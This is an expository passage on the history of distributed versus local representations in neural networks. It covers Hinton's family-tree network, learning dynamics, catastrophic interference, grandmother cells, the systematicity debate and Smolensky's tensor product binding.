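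Quinlan repeated the experiment 20 times with four randomly chosen test questions each time, again counting a question as right only if all 24 outputs were correct. FOIL got 78 of the 80 questions right and took about 11 seconds per trial. The network answered seven of its eight questions correctly, but a test that small makes the comparison weak. FOIL and the network made three errors in 88 answers. If both were equally accurate, at least one of those errors would fall among the network's eight answers about a quarter of the time.

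FOIL's rules contain variables that can stand for anyone, so a correct definition of "aunt" applies to every family. Hinton's network has one output unit for each of 24 people and would need new weights for a new person. But FOIL can learn a relationship only if the other relationships it is given are enough to define that relationship, and it doesn't produce a code for each person.

Hinton came back to the problem some fifteen years later with Alberto Paccanaro. By then he acknowledged that the 1986 network generalised poorly when many facts were missing. Paccanaro and Hinton, in *Learning Distributed Representations of Relational Data using Linear Relational Embedding* (2001), represented each person as a vector, a short list of numbers, and each relationship as a matrix, a square grid of numbers that turns one vector into another. Multiplying the vector **a** for Colin by the matrix R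 for "mother" should give a result close to the vector **b** for Victoria:

R**a** ≈ **b**

Training adjusts the numbers in the vectors and matrices. The obvious method is to reduce the squared distance between R**a** and **b** over all the facts, but this almost always shrinks everything to zero, where every distance is also zero. Paccanaro and Hinton instead made the right answer more probable than the other people, using

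P(**b** | R**a**) = exp(−‖R**a** − **b**‖²) / Σᵢ exp(−‖R**a** − **v**ᵢ‖²)

where the sum runs over the vectors **v**ᵢ of all 24 people. To raise this probability, the method has to bring R**a** close to **b** and keep it away from everyone else. As training went on, they gradually reduced the influence of the sum on the bottom, so that the plain distance became the goal once the vectors had spread out.

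The method could generally complete all 112 facts even when 28 of them, a quarter of the data, were left out of training. Hinton had left out only 4%. Part of the improvement probably comes from giving each person a single vector. The 1986 network has one code for Victoria when a question is about her and a separate one when she is the answer, and no weights connect the two. Hinton noted in his 1986 paper that such a scheme needs some way of recognising that both codes stand for the same person, but he did not pursue the problem.

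Paccanaro and Hinton also questioned the form of Hinton's test, which included only questions that have an answer. Of the 288 possible questions, 104 have one, and a user would not know in advance which ones. The tree does not include Christopher's father, for example, because Christopher is in the first generation. Paccanaro and Hinton added a "don't know" response and trained their system to give it for a few unanswerable questions. The system then nearly always chose "don't know" with full confidence when no answer existed, but it also gave that response some probability for a few questions that had an answer.

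### Why such features appear

None of this explains why gradual error correction should arrive at features like generation. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) gave an exact answer for a simplified network in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*. The network has one hidden layer and linear units, whose activity equals their total input. Its input is one-hot, with one unit for each item, and its outputs stand for the item's properties.

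A version of Saxe and colleagues' example has four items: a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow, the two animals move, the two plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own (flying, swimming, bark or petals). Saxe and colleagues used a standard method, the singular value decomposition, to break the table of items and properties into separate "modes". Each mode connects a contrast between items to the properties that go with it. For instance, one mode connects the contrast between animals and plants to moving and having roots. A mode's strength s measures how much of the table it accounts for.

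If the weights start out small, each mode grows independently of the others. Its strength in the network, a, rises from its starting value a₀ towards s along an S-shaped curve:

a(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

Here t is time and τ sets the speed of learning. From a small starting value ε, a mode needs a time of about (τ/s) ln(s/ε), so the network learns strong modes first. With ε = 0.001, the example gives these times:

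| Mode | Strength s | Learning time (in units of τ) |
|---|---|---|
| What all four items share | 2.65 | 3.0 |
| Animals or plants | 1.73 | 4.3 |
| Canary or salmon | 1 | 6.9 |
| Oak or rose | 1 | 6.9 |

The network learns to separate animals from plants before it separates the items within each group, and children tend to learn such distinctions in the same order. Saxe and colleagues showed that the hidden layer causes these stages. A linear network with direct connections from input to output can learn the same table, but all its modes grow at the same relative pace. In the network with a hidden layer, an item's code represents the item's position on each mode learned so far. Features emerge without anyone naming them because they are the strongest patterns in the data.

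The theory supports Hinton's general point but gives less support to his reading of single units. In the linear network, any rotation of the hidden code works equally well, so there is no mathematical reason for one unit to match one feature. Hinton's S-shaped units can't be rotated this freely, but he published the weights of only one trained network. In the example run that cybertronai analysed in most detail, three units separated the nationalities, two encoded generation and three encoded the branch, with some units encoding two of these features. The features reappeared, but were spread over more units than in Hinton's diagram.

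Linear networks also cannot transfer knowledge from one tree to the other. In *Analogies Emerge from Learning Dynamics in Neural Networks* (2017), Lampinen, Hsu and McClelland studied a tiny task with two matching halves that have no inputs or outputs in common. A linear network learned some of the shared structure because it reduced the error at first, but had to discard it to reach the best solution. A network with a non-linear output function kept the shared structure in about 75% of runs. In those runs, it produced the same pattern for both halves and pushed the outputs for the wrong half below zero, where the output function turned them into zeros.

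Lampinen and colleagues then trained a simplified version of the family-tree network from 100 different starting points. Hinton had used the same relationship input units for both families, but this version gave each family its own, as if one set stood for "uncle" and the other for the Italian "zio". The network still learned structure that the two trees shared. Lampinen and colleagues broke the learned weights down into modes and counted those that represented matching people more similarly than chance would predict. The median was four per run, and every run had at least one.

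The two trees also match in a second way, which Hinton had not discussed. The English tree fits the Italian one equally well when it is flipped from left to right and the sexes are swapped, so that Christopher corresponds to Francesca instead of Roberto. With separate relationship units, nothing favors either match, and most networks seemed to learn parts of both.

The theory of Saxe and colleagues predicts what a network will learn from its examples. It does not specify what the network ought to conclude from them, so it does not fill the gap that Hinton described in 1986. Its predictions have held up beyond linear networks. In *Extending a Mathematical Theory of the Emergence of Knowledge from the Experience* (2025), Jones and McClelland applied it to a minimal transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. They trained it on 92 sentences such as "robin can fly", which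 have the same three-part form as Hinton's facts. The transformer first learned which words can follow "can" or "has", whatever the item, and only then which of them are true of a robin. The structure of the sentences predicted how this learning unfolded. The pattern of similarities among the transformer's codes for its eight plants and animals had an average correlation of 0.73 with the patterns in ten large language models.

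## Interference, opacity and the case for one unit per concept

Hinton's family-tree network had one unit for each person at its input and its output, and used distributed codes only in between. Some researchers who built networks of simple units thought the codes in between should also be close to one unit per concept. The main group worked at the University of Rochester, where Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard developed a general network model for cognitive science and presented it in *Connectionist Models and Their Properties* (1982). McClelland (1988) credited them with the term "connectionist models", which came to cover the PDP group's networks as well.

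Both groups stored knowledge in weighted connections and accepted what Feldman called the 100-step rule. People can do many simple tasks in a few hundred milliseconds, only about a hundred times as long as a neuron takes to respond, so the brain can't be working through a long program one step at a time. The groups disagreed over how many units should stand for one concept.

### Feldman's compact codes

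Feldman (1986), in *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge*, rejected two extremes, a "punctate" code that gives each concept its own neuron and a "holographic" code in which every unit takes part in representing every concept. He proposed that each concept corresponds to overlapping activity among 3 to 100 units, which is much closer to the punctate extreme.

A common objection to punctate codes is that neurons die, and a concept would be lost with its neuron. Feldman thought this a weak objection. He estimated that a person loses about 100,000 of 100 billion neurons each day, which gives any one neuron a 2.6% chance of dying within 70 years. If three neurons stood for the same concept, the chance of losing all three would be about 1 in 60,000, and with five neurons, about 1 in 90 million.

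He was more impressed by a shortage of neurons. Vision registers at least six properties at each point: orientation, intensity, hue, depth, direction of motion and size. With ten values for each, one unit per combination would take a million units per point. There are about a million points to cover, so the total would be ten times the number of neurons in the brain. His answer was a relative of coarse coding called coarse-fine coding, in which each unit is precise about one property and vague about the rest. If there are K properties with N values each, and a unit covers D values of every property it is vague about, the number of units per point is

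T = K N (N/D)ᴷ⁻¹

With K = 6, N = 10 and D = 5, this gives 6 × 10 × 2⁵ = 1,920 units instead of a million. Walters analysed the same idea in *Properties of Connectionist Variable Representations*, alongside codes that give each value its own unit and codes that represent a value by one unit's level of activity.

As in Hinton's scheme, the saving in units brings back the binding problem, in this case when two lines of different size and orientation appear at the same place. Feldman called such confusion cross-talk and considered it the basic problem of all shared codes. It also arises when one part of a network uses another part's code. Suppose a network does multiplication and represents the number 2 by turning on two units, "less than 3" and "even". If it has to multiply 1 by 4, the 1 turns on "less than 3" and the 4 turns on "even". The network then behaves as if a 2 were present and may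 answer 8. Separate connections for the two numbers would fix this error, but Feldman thought the example showed how delicate such computation is.

### His case against holographic codes

Most of Feldman's arguments against the holographic extreme also start from cross-talk. If "grandmother" and "the White House" are both patterns over all the units, thinking of grandmother at the White House garbles the two. David Willshaw had found that, to avoid this in an associative memory, the number of active units per pattern should grow only as the logarithm of the total number of units. A memory of a million units should therefore use about 20 active units per concept, which falls within Feldman's compact range.

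In 1989 Hinton reported the same mathematical result, adding that a memory built this way can store close to 69% of its theoretical capacity with few errors. He also conceded that distributed codes can make it "difficult to represent several different things at the same time". He proposed the same remedy as in 1986, a separate group of units for each role.

Feldman then asked how a concept could travel from the visual areas of the brain to those for speech. A pattern over a whole region would need a bundle of connections as wide as the region, and the cortex has far fewer long-distance connections than local ones. If only some units had long-distance connections, those units would already form a compact code. Sending one concept at a time would prevent cross-talk, but Feldman thought this would be far too slow for someone watching a cowboy film, where horse, rider, saddle and hat appear together.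 Sending the patterns for a horse and a chair at once might produce the pattern for a rocking horse. Hinton's role groups would prevent that mix-up, but only by using more long-distance connections.

Feldman made a similar calculation for connections inside a memory. Linking a concept that occupies N units to M others takes N × M connections, but adding one intermediate unit reduces this to N + M. With N = 100 and M = 1,000, that is 100,000 connections against 1,100. The comparison assumes that the connections are used only for this concept. If the 1,000 other concepts are patterns over a second group of 100 units, 10,000 connections join the two groups and are shared by every pair of concepts, just as sixteen connections stored both the rose and the steak. These connections can store only a limited number of pairs before the associations interfere with one another.

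Feldman considered structure the most serious problem for distributed representations. A set of microfeatures for grandmother does not record that she has two legs, the left slightly shorter than the right, and there is no obvious way to look up her hair colour at different ages. A compact network can have units for the parts and connections that say how they fit together. But he admitted that nobody had made general relations between concepts work in compact networks except in simple cases.

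His biological argument was that the brain contains detailed maps and specialised areas, and that at most 10,000 neurons could be as fully connected as a holographic memory requires. This is not an objection to the 1986 chapter, because Hinton and colleagues placed their distributed patterns inside separate modules, although cross-talk and wiring remain problems within each module. In the epilogue they added to *Perceptrons* in 1988, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert similarly attributed the brain's abilities to many small, specialised networks joined in particular ways, rather than to one large uniform network. The PDP researchers already agreed with them about the brain as a whole, but disagreed about how much a designer has to build in.

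### Is the pattern really there?

Feldman also thought that his opponents misread their own results. In the word-reading model that McClelland and Rumelhart built before the PDP project, a letter is easier to recognise inside a pronounceable non-word than alone, because units for similarly spelled words jointly support it. James Anderson and Hinton had written that distributed patterns over the word units represent such non-words. Feldman replied that this was literally untrue, because nothing in the network encodes a non-word's length or pronunciation, and the network could not recognise the non-word if it appeared again. He preferred to say that, for this one task, the network behaves as if it had such a representation.

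Feldman was equally sceptical of the demonstrations of generalisation. In a typical case, he wrote, a researcher picks the properties that a generalisation depends on, uses them as the distributed code and then finds that the network generalises. A different generalisation about the same words needs a different code and a separate experiment. This is a fair description of McClelland and Rumelhart's dog simulation, whose patterns they wrote themselves, but not of Hinton's family-tree network, published the same year, which had to discover features such as generation on its own. Feldman called back-propagation the best method known for studying learning in networks with structure.

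Compact codes are easy to inspect, which lets a designer express a specific theory and test it. Hinton wrote in 1989 that a distributed network may be so hard to program by hand that it has to learn. Its users must then find out what it has learned, as Sejnowski and Rosenberg did with NETtalk. Feldman acknowledged a complaint against compact codes, that anyone can encode any theory in explicit units and learn nothing general about intelligence. He regarded the choice between compact and distributed codes as partly a matter of scientific taste.

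Some theorists hoped to show mathematically that local and distributed codes are equivalent. If a concept is a pattern of numbers over many units, one can choose new axes so that the concept lies along a single axis, which makes the distributed code local. Feldman gave three reasons why this fails. Units have thresholds, which a change of axes does not preserve. A single change of axes can separate only as many concepts as there are units. The two networks also compute differently, because only the local one has a single unit for the concept that other units can respond to directly.

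### What "distributed" means

Researchers used "distributed" for everything from a full hologram to two units that help to code one concept, and Feldman concluded that "the term has lost its usefulness". Hinton also saw much confusion over the term, but he attributed it to a missing reference point. He argued that a code is local or distributed only relative to a language for describing things. The code is distributed if one word in the language corresponds to a pattern of units that also take part in other patterns. The same network can be local relative to a different language. In the table of four animals, the third unit belongs to a distributed code for gorillas and tigers, but it is a local code relative to a language with the single word "large".

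The philosopher Tim van Gelder complained that nobody had given a general, systematic account of distribution. In his dissertation, *Distributed Representation* (1989), he argued that its essence is superposition, meaning that the same space holds several contents at once. Researchers who study language models now use "superposition" more narrowly. In a 1991 survey, he distinguished superposition from extendedness, where a representation takes up many units whether or not anything else uses them. Five neurons that represent only one's grandmother are extended but not superposed. By this standard, Feldman's spare copies are not distributed, while his overlapping codes partly are.

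Van Gelder's definition is stricter than the one from 1986. Hinton and colleagues required each unit to help represent many things, but a group of units usually represents only one of them at a time. The weights are a clearer case of superposition, because they always hold everything the network has learned. Van Gelder concluded from his definition that distributed schemes are essentially incompatible with both symbols and mental images as cognitive science usually defines them. This depends heavily on accepting the definition. Feldman's compact codes, in which a few shared units stand for each concept, are hard to classify as either local or distributed.

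### Catastrophic interference

When the same weights store everything a network has learned, new learning can damage all of it. Hinton and colleagues pointed this out in 1986, but in 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen found that the damage could be far worse than anyone had described. They trained a back-propagation network on simple sums. According to Hetherington and Seidenberg's *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?* (1989), the network had 28 input units, 50 hidden units and 24 output units, and represented each digit by turning on three neighbouring units.

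McCloskey and Cohen taught a network the sums involving 1, such as 1 + 3, until it made no errors. They then taught it only the sums involving 2. After one pass through the new sums, it got 57% of the old ones right, and after two passes 30%. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that accuracy reached 1% after about ten passes and zero by the fifteenth. When Hetherington and Seidenberg repeated the experiment five times, the average score on 16 old sums fell to 8.6 after one pass and 2.8 after five.

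In 1959 Jean Barnes and Benton Underwood had volunteers learn pairs of a nonsense syllable and an adjective, such as "dax–regal", and then learn new adjectives for the same syllables. The volunteers gradually forgot the old pairs but could still recall more than half of them after learning the new ones. In their second experiment, McCloskey and Cohen gave a network a similar task, with extra input units to indicate which list to answer from. The network lost nearly all the old pairs before it got a single new one right, as *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly, 1995) pointed out. Researchers still return to this task, for example in *One system for learning and remembering episodes and rules* (2024).

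Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, examined the ability to tell whether one has met an item before. He used back-propagation to train networks on items in sequence, teaching them to reproduce each item at the output. These networks also quickly forgot well-learned items as they studied new ones, and further learning could make them worse at telling studied items from new ones. French's review cites Noel and Amanda Sharkey, who called this second effect catastrophic remembering and explained that once a network has learned to reproduce enough items, it can reproduce almost anything, so every item looks familiar.

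### Why the old answers disappear

The small ape network shows how the damage depends on overlap. Suppose an item turns on a set of units, and the network has learned to give the output 1 for it. A new item turns on an equal number of units, and the two sets have a fraction s of their units in common. Before any lesson about the new item, the network's output for it is s, which is the carry-over from the old item. Now suppose the right output for the new item is 0, and the network practises only that. The correction spreads evenly over the new item's active units and lowers the weights of the shared ones. Afterwards the output for the old item is

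1 − s²

| Fraction of active units in common (s) | Output for the new item before its lesson | Output for the old item after the new lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 (apes) | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.86 (sums) | 0.86 | 0.27 |

The last row uses the overlap in McCloskey and Cohen's sums. The sum 1 + 3 activates seven input units, counting one for the plus sign, and 2 + 3 activates six of the same seven. This arithmetic is only a guide, because a real network has hidden units whose codes also change, and one pass through the new sums includes a whole set of such lessons.

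Reducing the overlap from 0.5 to 0.1 cuts the damage from 0.25 to 0.01, but it also cuts the useful carry-over from 0.5 to 0.1. This trade-off became central to attempts to reduce forgetting. French traced the forgetting to the single set of shared weights that gives networks their ability to generalise. He also noted that small changes in the weights can have drastic effects. In 1990 John Kolen and Jordan Pollack had shown that even for exclusive-or, tiny changes in the starting weights can greatly change how long a network takes to learn.

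### Relearning and mixed practice

Hetherington and Seidenberg questioned whether the network had really lost the old sums. After training on the 2s had wiped out the 1s, they trained the network on the 1s again, together with new sums involving 3. It relearned the 1s faster than it learned the 3s. After three passes its accuracy on the 1s had risen from 12.5% to 86.3%, and after five it was 97.5%. Hinton and colleagues had found the same quick recovery in their damaged word network. French reported, however, that later work found cases of deeper loss.

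They also objected to the order of training. Children do not finish all the 1s before they see a 2, because school exercises keep mixing in earlier problems. Hetherington and Seidenberg therefore trained a network in five stages, adding new sums while gradually phasing out old ones. They then trained it on other sums alone. After 35 passes and 2,730 trials without any 1s, the network still got 91% of the 1s right.

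This is a good answer for arithmetic, but, as Hetherington and Seidenberg accepted, it doesn't help with Ratcliff's results, because people in a recognition experiment do see one list after another and still remember the earlier items.

### Less overlap

French's remedy was to make the codes overlap less. After each pattern, his method slightly raised the activity of the most active hidden units and lowered the rest, so that each item came to use only a few units. This greatly reduced forgetting as long as there were not too many patterns. *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* describes another of his methods, in which a separate network learns a prototype for each desired output. The main network then makes its hidden pattern for a new item resemble the matching prototype and differ from the previous item's pattern. The resulting codes are still distributed but well separated.

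These "semi-distributed" codes lose some of the benefits of overlap. French's review reports that networks with sparse codes generalise and discriminate less well. It also describes ALCOVE, a model in which the width of each hidden unit's response can be adjusted. Wider responses produce more interference, while narrow enough responses eliminate it and make the model in effect a localist network. The remedy thus moved distributed networks some way towards the compact codes that Feldman had recommended, though for a different reason.

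Other repairs did not change the codes. Ken McRae and Phil Hetherington first trained a network on a random sample from a subject with strong regularities. Later learning then caused no interference, because new items mostly fitted the regularities it had already learned. For cases where the old examples are no longer available, Anthony Robins fed random inputs to the trained network, recorded its outputs and mixed these pairs with the new material. Training on the pairs roughly preserves what the network used to compute, though rehearsing the real examples works better.

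### Two memory systems

McClelland and colleagues interpreted the failure differently. They thought that a network that learns slowly from interleaved examples, with old and new material mixed together, is good at finding structure, and that it was a mistake to force it to learn arbitrary facts quickly. To show how such a network uses structure, they took one that Rumelhart had trained on facts about plants and animals. They then taught it only what kind of thing a sparrow is, mixing this lesson with the old facts. The network gave the sparrow a code similar to those for the robin and the canary, and it correctly answered other questions about the sparrow when the answer was the same for both of those birds.

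They proposed that the brain has a separate system for quick learning, centred on the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe. This system stores a new experience at once, then reinstates it many times in the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, among other experiences. Each repetition changes the neocortex slightly. Because old facts keep returning between the new ones, the neocortex can absorb the new facts without losing the old ones.

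The evidence for two memory systems came mainly from amnesia. People with damage to the hippocampal system lose recent memories but keep remote ones, and in severe cases the loss reaches back 15 years or more. In two experiments, rats that received such damage within a day of an experience performed at chance when tested, while rats damaged later did much better. An older memory can thus survive where a newer one does not, which would be hard to explain if memories only faded. The theory explains why consolidation should be slow, and attributes the brain's two systems partly to catastrophic interference. It also implies that one network with overlapping codes and a single learning speed is not a model of all human memory.

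Networks and living creatures differ less clearly than the word-list experiments suggest. French described rats that learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then after 8, then after 40 again. They relearned the 40-second delay no faster than they had first learned it, as if they had forgotten it. Rats that had originally learned both delays together could switch back quickly. *Catastrophic Interference in Human Motor Learning* (1995) reports that people learning a movement task also showed catastrophic interference under some conditions and seemed immune to it under others.

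Forgetting remains a practical problem for large networks in 2026. Developers train language models on enormous shuffled mixtures of text, which is a form of interleaved practice. A model later trained on one narrow subject can lose other abilities, so developers commonly mix in earlier material or change only a small part of the weights. To supply new facts, they often leave the weights unchanged and include the facts in the model's input text.

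### Neurons for one person

While modellers worked on forgetting, the argument for dedicated units shifted to psychology and neuroscience. Page's 2000 manifesto defended local codes in psychological models. In 2009 Jeffrey Bowers went further and claimed that the brain uses "grandmother cells", neurons that each stand for one object or person.

Much of the evidence comes from people with epilepsy, whose neurons researchers can record through electrodes. *A theory of the brain* (Roy, 2012) collects the best-known cases. One neuron responded to seven very different pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston but not to other actresses or other blonde women. Another responded to pictures of Saddam Hussein, to his written name and to a computer's pronunciation of it, but to nothing else the patient saw or heard. These neurons respond to a particular person rather than a particular image, and most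 theorists of the 1980s had no evidence of such neurons.

Other cells in the same region respond to two things. One fired for the Tower of Pisa and the Eiffel Tower but not for other landmarks, and another fired for a spider and a snake but not for other animals. In 2010 David Plaut and McClelland replied to Bowers. Roy summarises the standard argument, which he attributes to them among others, as requiring a localist cell to respond to only one class of stimulus. He rejected that requirement. In McClelland and Rumelhart's word-reading model, which is widely called localist, a letter unit responds to many words. Roy considers a unit localist if an observer can interpret its activity without knowing what other units are doing.

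By that test, Roy could count the cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges at a particular angle as local, and conclude that local codes are widespread in the brain. But Hinton's microfeatures would pass the test too, because a unit for "large" has a meaning of its own. The towers neuron is likewise a local code for "famous tower" and part of a distributed code for "Eiffel Tower". So the broader definition makes local codes seem widespread mostly because it includes codes that the 1986 authors called distributed.

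Roy's most striking evidence is a 2010 experiment by Moran Cerf and colleagues. They found four neurons in each patient that each responded to a different image. The patient then saw two of the images overlaid, each at half strength, and tried to bring out one of them by thinking about it. Ten times a second, a computer strengthened the image whose neuron was firing more. The patients succeeded in 596 of 864 trials (69%), brought out the wrong image in 202 and ran out of time in 66.

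Roy argued that the Aniston cell must have a meaning by itself, since the computer needed no other cell to interpret it. But the computer only had to choose between two known images. The "large" unit from the four-animal table could steer a display between a chimpanzee and a gorilla equally well, though it is also on for a tiger. The experiment shows that a person can control such a neuron by thinking and that an outside observer can use it as a signal, but not how many other neurons the patient's brain relies on to recognise Aniston.

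Recordings also cannot show that a neuron responds to only one thing, because researchers can test only a small part of what a patient knows. Suppose a person can recognise 10,000 things and a neuron responds to 50 of them. If a researcher shows the person 100 of the 10,000 at random and the neuron responds to one, there is a 61% chance that it will respond to none of the other 99 and so look like a grandmother cell.

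The same reasoning counts against the smallest codes. In a 2016 essay, included in the collection *Representation in the Brain* (Roy, Perlovsky and colleagues, 2018), Feldman dismissed the single grandmother cell as a straw man and wrote that 10 to 100 units code each item, with some overlap between items. If a brain region had ten million neurons and used 100 for each item, a researcher who recorded 50 neurons and showed 100 pictures would expect 50 × 100 × 100 / 10,000,000 = 0.05 responses, or one in every twenty experiments. Researchers find responsive cells much more often. Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues estimated in 2008 that about 40% of the neurons in this part of the brain are tuned in this explicit way. Either many more than 100 neurons code each familiar person, or each neuron helps code many more things than the pictures reveal.

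## Can distributed patterns represent structure?

Codes for single things, such as an ape or an actress, are not enough for thought, because "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" have the same parts but different meanings. Hinton and colleagues raised this problem themselves at the end of their 1986 chapter and wrote that supporters of distributed codes often avoided it.

### Wholes, parts and roles

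In a semantic network, a whole is a node with labelled links to the nodes for its parts, and all these nodes can be active together. A distributed code represents different things as alternative patterns over the same units, so it seems unable to represent a whole and its parts at the same time. For example, a network has to represent John to find his father, but if both men are patterns over the same units, representing John blocks the pattern for his father.

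Adding together the patterns for an object's parts doesn't represent how the parts make up the whole. Hinton and colleagues had already let one pattern contain another to show that one thing is a kind of another, so the pattern for a chimpanzee contains the pattern for an ape. If the pattern for a car contained the pattern for a wheel, the network would treat the car as a kind of wheel.

Hinton and colleagues' solution was to treat a whole as parts that play particular roles. The network combines the pattern for a part's identity with the pattern for its role to form a new pattern, such as one for "John as agent". The pattern for the whole is the sum of these combinations, plus some features of its own. The pattern for "John as agent" does not contain John's ordinary pattern, so the network needs a way to convert one into the other. They sketched a design with one group of units for the identity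 in focus, another for the role in focus, and a further group for each role. The pattern for the role in focus determines which role group exchanges signals with the identity group.

Hinton and colleagues compared the combination of identity and role to a pointer in a conventional computer. A pointer is the address of another record, and it lets a structure refer to something without copying it in full. They considered "the essence of symbol processing" to be the ability to expand any part into a full structure and to pack a full structure into a reduced form.

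*Learning Semantic Features* (Hinton and Sejnowski, 1984) had already described a limitation of this scheme. If each slot in a structure has its own group of units, each slot can hold only one pattern, so the network can represent only one structure of that type at a time. The paper's simulation also showed that a network can learn features of objects from the way slots constrain each other. A Boltzmann machine was trained on pairs of objects, one from A to H and one from S to Z. If the first object came from A to D, the second came from S to V 90% of the time, and E to H was paired with W to Z equally often. After 5,000 pairs, one hidden unit detected whether the first object was in A to D, another detected whether the second was in W to Z, and the two inhibited each other. The objects had no built-in similarities, so these features could only have come from the constraints between the slots.

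Hinton and colleagues thought the limit of one structure at a time might be realistic, because people also seem able to process only a few structures of the same kind at once. In their chapter, they described a mechanism for roles but did not simulate it.

### The argument from systematicity

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that the mind cannot be a network of this kind at the level psychology describes. Both defended the "Classical" view that thinking operates on symbols, much as a computer program does.

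Fodor and Pylyshyn granted that both sides believe in mental representations, but argued that the only basic relation between representations in a network is causal: one excites or inhibits another. In a Classical system, representations also have parts. Suppose a network has a node labelled "A&B" that excites a node labelled "A". The labels are there for the reader, and changing them would not change what the network does. A Classical machine instead writes the expression "A&B", which contains "A" as a part, and follows the rule that whenever it has written something of the form P&Q, it writes P. The same rule takes it from "C&D" to "C".

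Fodor and Pylyshyn's main evidence was what they called systematicity. No native speaker can say that John loves the girl but not that the girl loves John. Someone who learned a language from a phrase book could, because any phrase can be memorised without the others. Understanding a sentence involves having the thought it expresses, so they argued that thought must be systematic too. They were willing to bet that the same holds for animals without language, and that an animal able to learn to choose the picture in which a square is larger than a triangle could also learn to choose the reverse. Inference is also systematic, in that people who conclude that John went to the store when told that he went with one other person, or with three, also conclude it when told that he went with two.

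Fodor and Pylyshyn explained this by saying that the two thoughts about John and the girl consist of the same parts, put together by the same rules, and that each part means about the same thing in both. Anyone who can form one thought can therefore form the other. A network, however, can have a node for one thought without having a node for the other. A designer could add the nodes in pairs, but that would stipulate systematicity without explaining it.

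This leaves a dilemma. If networks have no structured representations, they cannot explain systematicity. If they have such representations, along with processes that respond to the structure, they implement a Classical system, and psychologists can learn no more about thinking from them than they could learn about a program from a computer's circuits. Fodor and Pylyshyn did not object to networks as implementations. They also avoided relying on the idea that people can in principle understand infinitely many sentences, because Rumelhart and McClelland had refused to treat this ability as essential to human thought.

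### Features are not parts

Fodor and Pylyshyn rejected the reply that microfeatures are the parts of a distributed pattern, arguing that it confuses being true of a thing with being part of its concept. If the pattern for "cup" includes a unit for "has a handle", the unit represents a property of cups. It is not part of the concept in the way that the word "Mary" is part of the sentence "John loves Mary". Similarly, "is an unmarried man" defines "is a bachelor" but is not part of it.

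They then considered features that include a role, which they took to be the proposal of Hinton and colleagues. Suppose the thought that John loves Mary is the set of features John-agent, loves and Mary-patient. Adding the thought that Bill hates Sally gives six features, but the thoughts that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary give the same six, so the binding problem returns. Finer features, such as "agent of a loving of Mary", would separate the two cases, but a mind would then need about as many features as its language has sentences. John-agent and John-patient would also be as unrelated as John-agent and "has a handle", so nothing would explain why a mind that has one also has the other.

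Hinton's family-tree network is open to this last objection, because it has two unconnected codes for each person, one for questions and one for answers. The objection is weaker against the 1986 chapter, where the same machinery would produce the pattern for "John as agent" from John's ordinary pattern, so anyone the network could represent could fill any role. But Fodor and Pylyshyn were right that the idea still needed working out.

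### Does implementation matter?

Some critics attacked the dilemma instead of trying to build structured networks. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, agreed that networks are theories of implementation but denied that this makes them irrelevant to psychology. For example, a program could add two numbers by repeatedly subtracting 1 from one and adding it to the other. Adding a million to a million would take a million steps. People do the sum in less than a second, so by Feldman's 100-step rule they cannot be using this program. Facts about the hardware can therefore rule out a theory of how people add.

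Chater and Oaksford also thought that Fodor and Pylyshyn had unknowingly conceded that psychologists cannot explain some behaviour from rules alone. Fodor and Pylyshyn had said that rule-following behaviour is often graded and noisy because rules interact with the physical properties of whatever carries them out.

The philosopher David Chalmers argued in *Connectionism and compositionality* (1993) that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument applied to too many networks. They began with a network that has one node per concept and then asserted that nothing would change if each node were a pattern over many units. If that were right, their conclusion would apply to every network, including one built to implement a general-purpose computer, which they agreed could handle structure. Chalmers thought their mistake was to assume that each concept is tied to fixed units, when a distributed pattern for a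 concept can vary with the concept's place in a larger structure.

He admitted that the argument could also be read as the claim that no system can handle structure unless its representations literally contain their parts. That version would exempt implementations, but he objected that it assumes its own conclusion.

### Coffee, turtles and Ferraris

Paul Smolensky, a contributor to the 1986 volumes, sought a position between the two sides of the dilemma. In *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988), he held that units correspond to features finer than the concepts people consciously use. To find the part of a pattern that represents coffee, one might subtract the pattern for "can without coffee" from the pattern for "can with coffee", which would leave features of ground coffee. Doing the same with "tree with coffee" would leave features of beans on a branch, and with "man with coffee",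 features of a hot drink in a cup. On this view, the concept of coffee is a family of similar patterns, and which one occurs depends on the context.

Fodor and Pylyshyn replied with an example. Turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. If "slower than" means something different in the two premises, the conclusion does not follow. Saying that the meanings are similar does not help unless someone can specify a kind of similarity that guarantees the conclusion, and nobody had.

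The coffee example explains how a meaning can shift with context, but not how a network could represent who loves whom. Smolensky (1990) gave a method for this in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*.

### Multiplying fillers by roles

Smolensky called whatever occupies a role its filler. His method, the tensor product, uses one binding unit for every pair of a filler unit and a role unit. The activity of a binding unit is the product of the activities of its pair. To represent a whole structure, the network adds up the patterns for all its filler–role pairs:

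s = Σᵢ **f**ᵢ ⊗ **r**ᵢ

Here **f**ᵢ is the pattern of a filler, **r**ᵢ is the pattern of its role, and ⊗ multiplies every element of one by every element of the other.

Suppose John is the pattern (1, 0, 1) and Mary is (0, 1, 1), so that they share the third unit. Let the role of agent be (1, 1) and that of patient (1, −1). Leaving out the verb, the two sentences produce these activities in the six binding units:

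| Filler unit | "John loves Mary", role unit 1 | "John loves Mary", role unit 2 | "Mary loves John", role unit 1 | "Mary loves John", role unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Without roles, adding the patterns for John and Mary gives (1, 1, 2) for both sentences. With roles, the two sentences have different patterns, even though the same six units represent both people.

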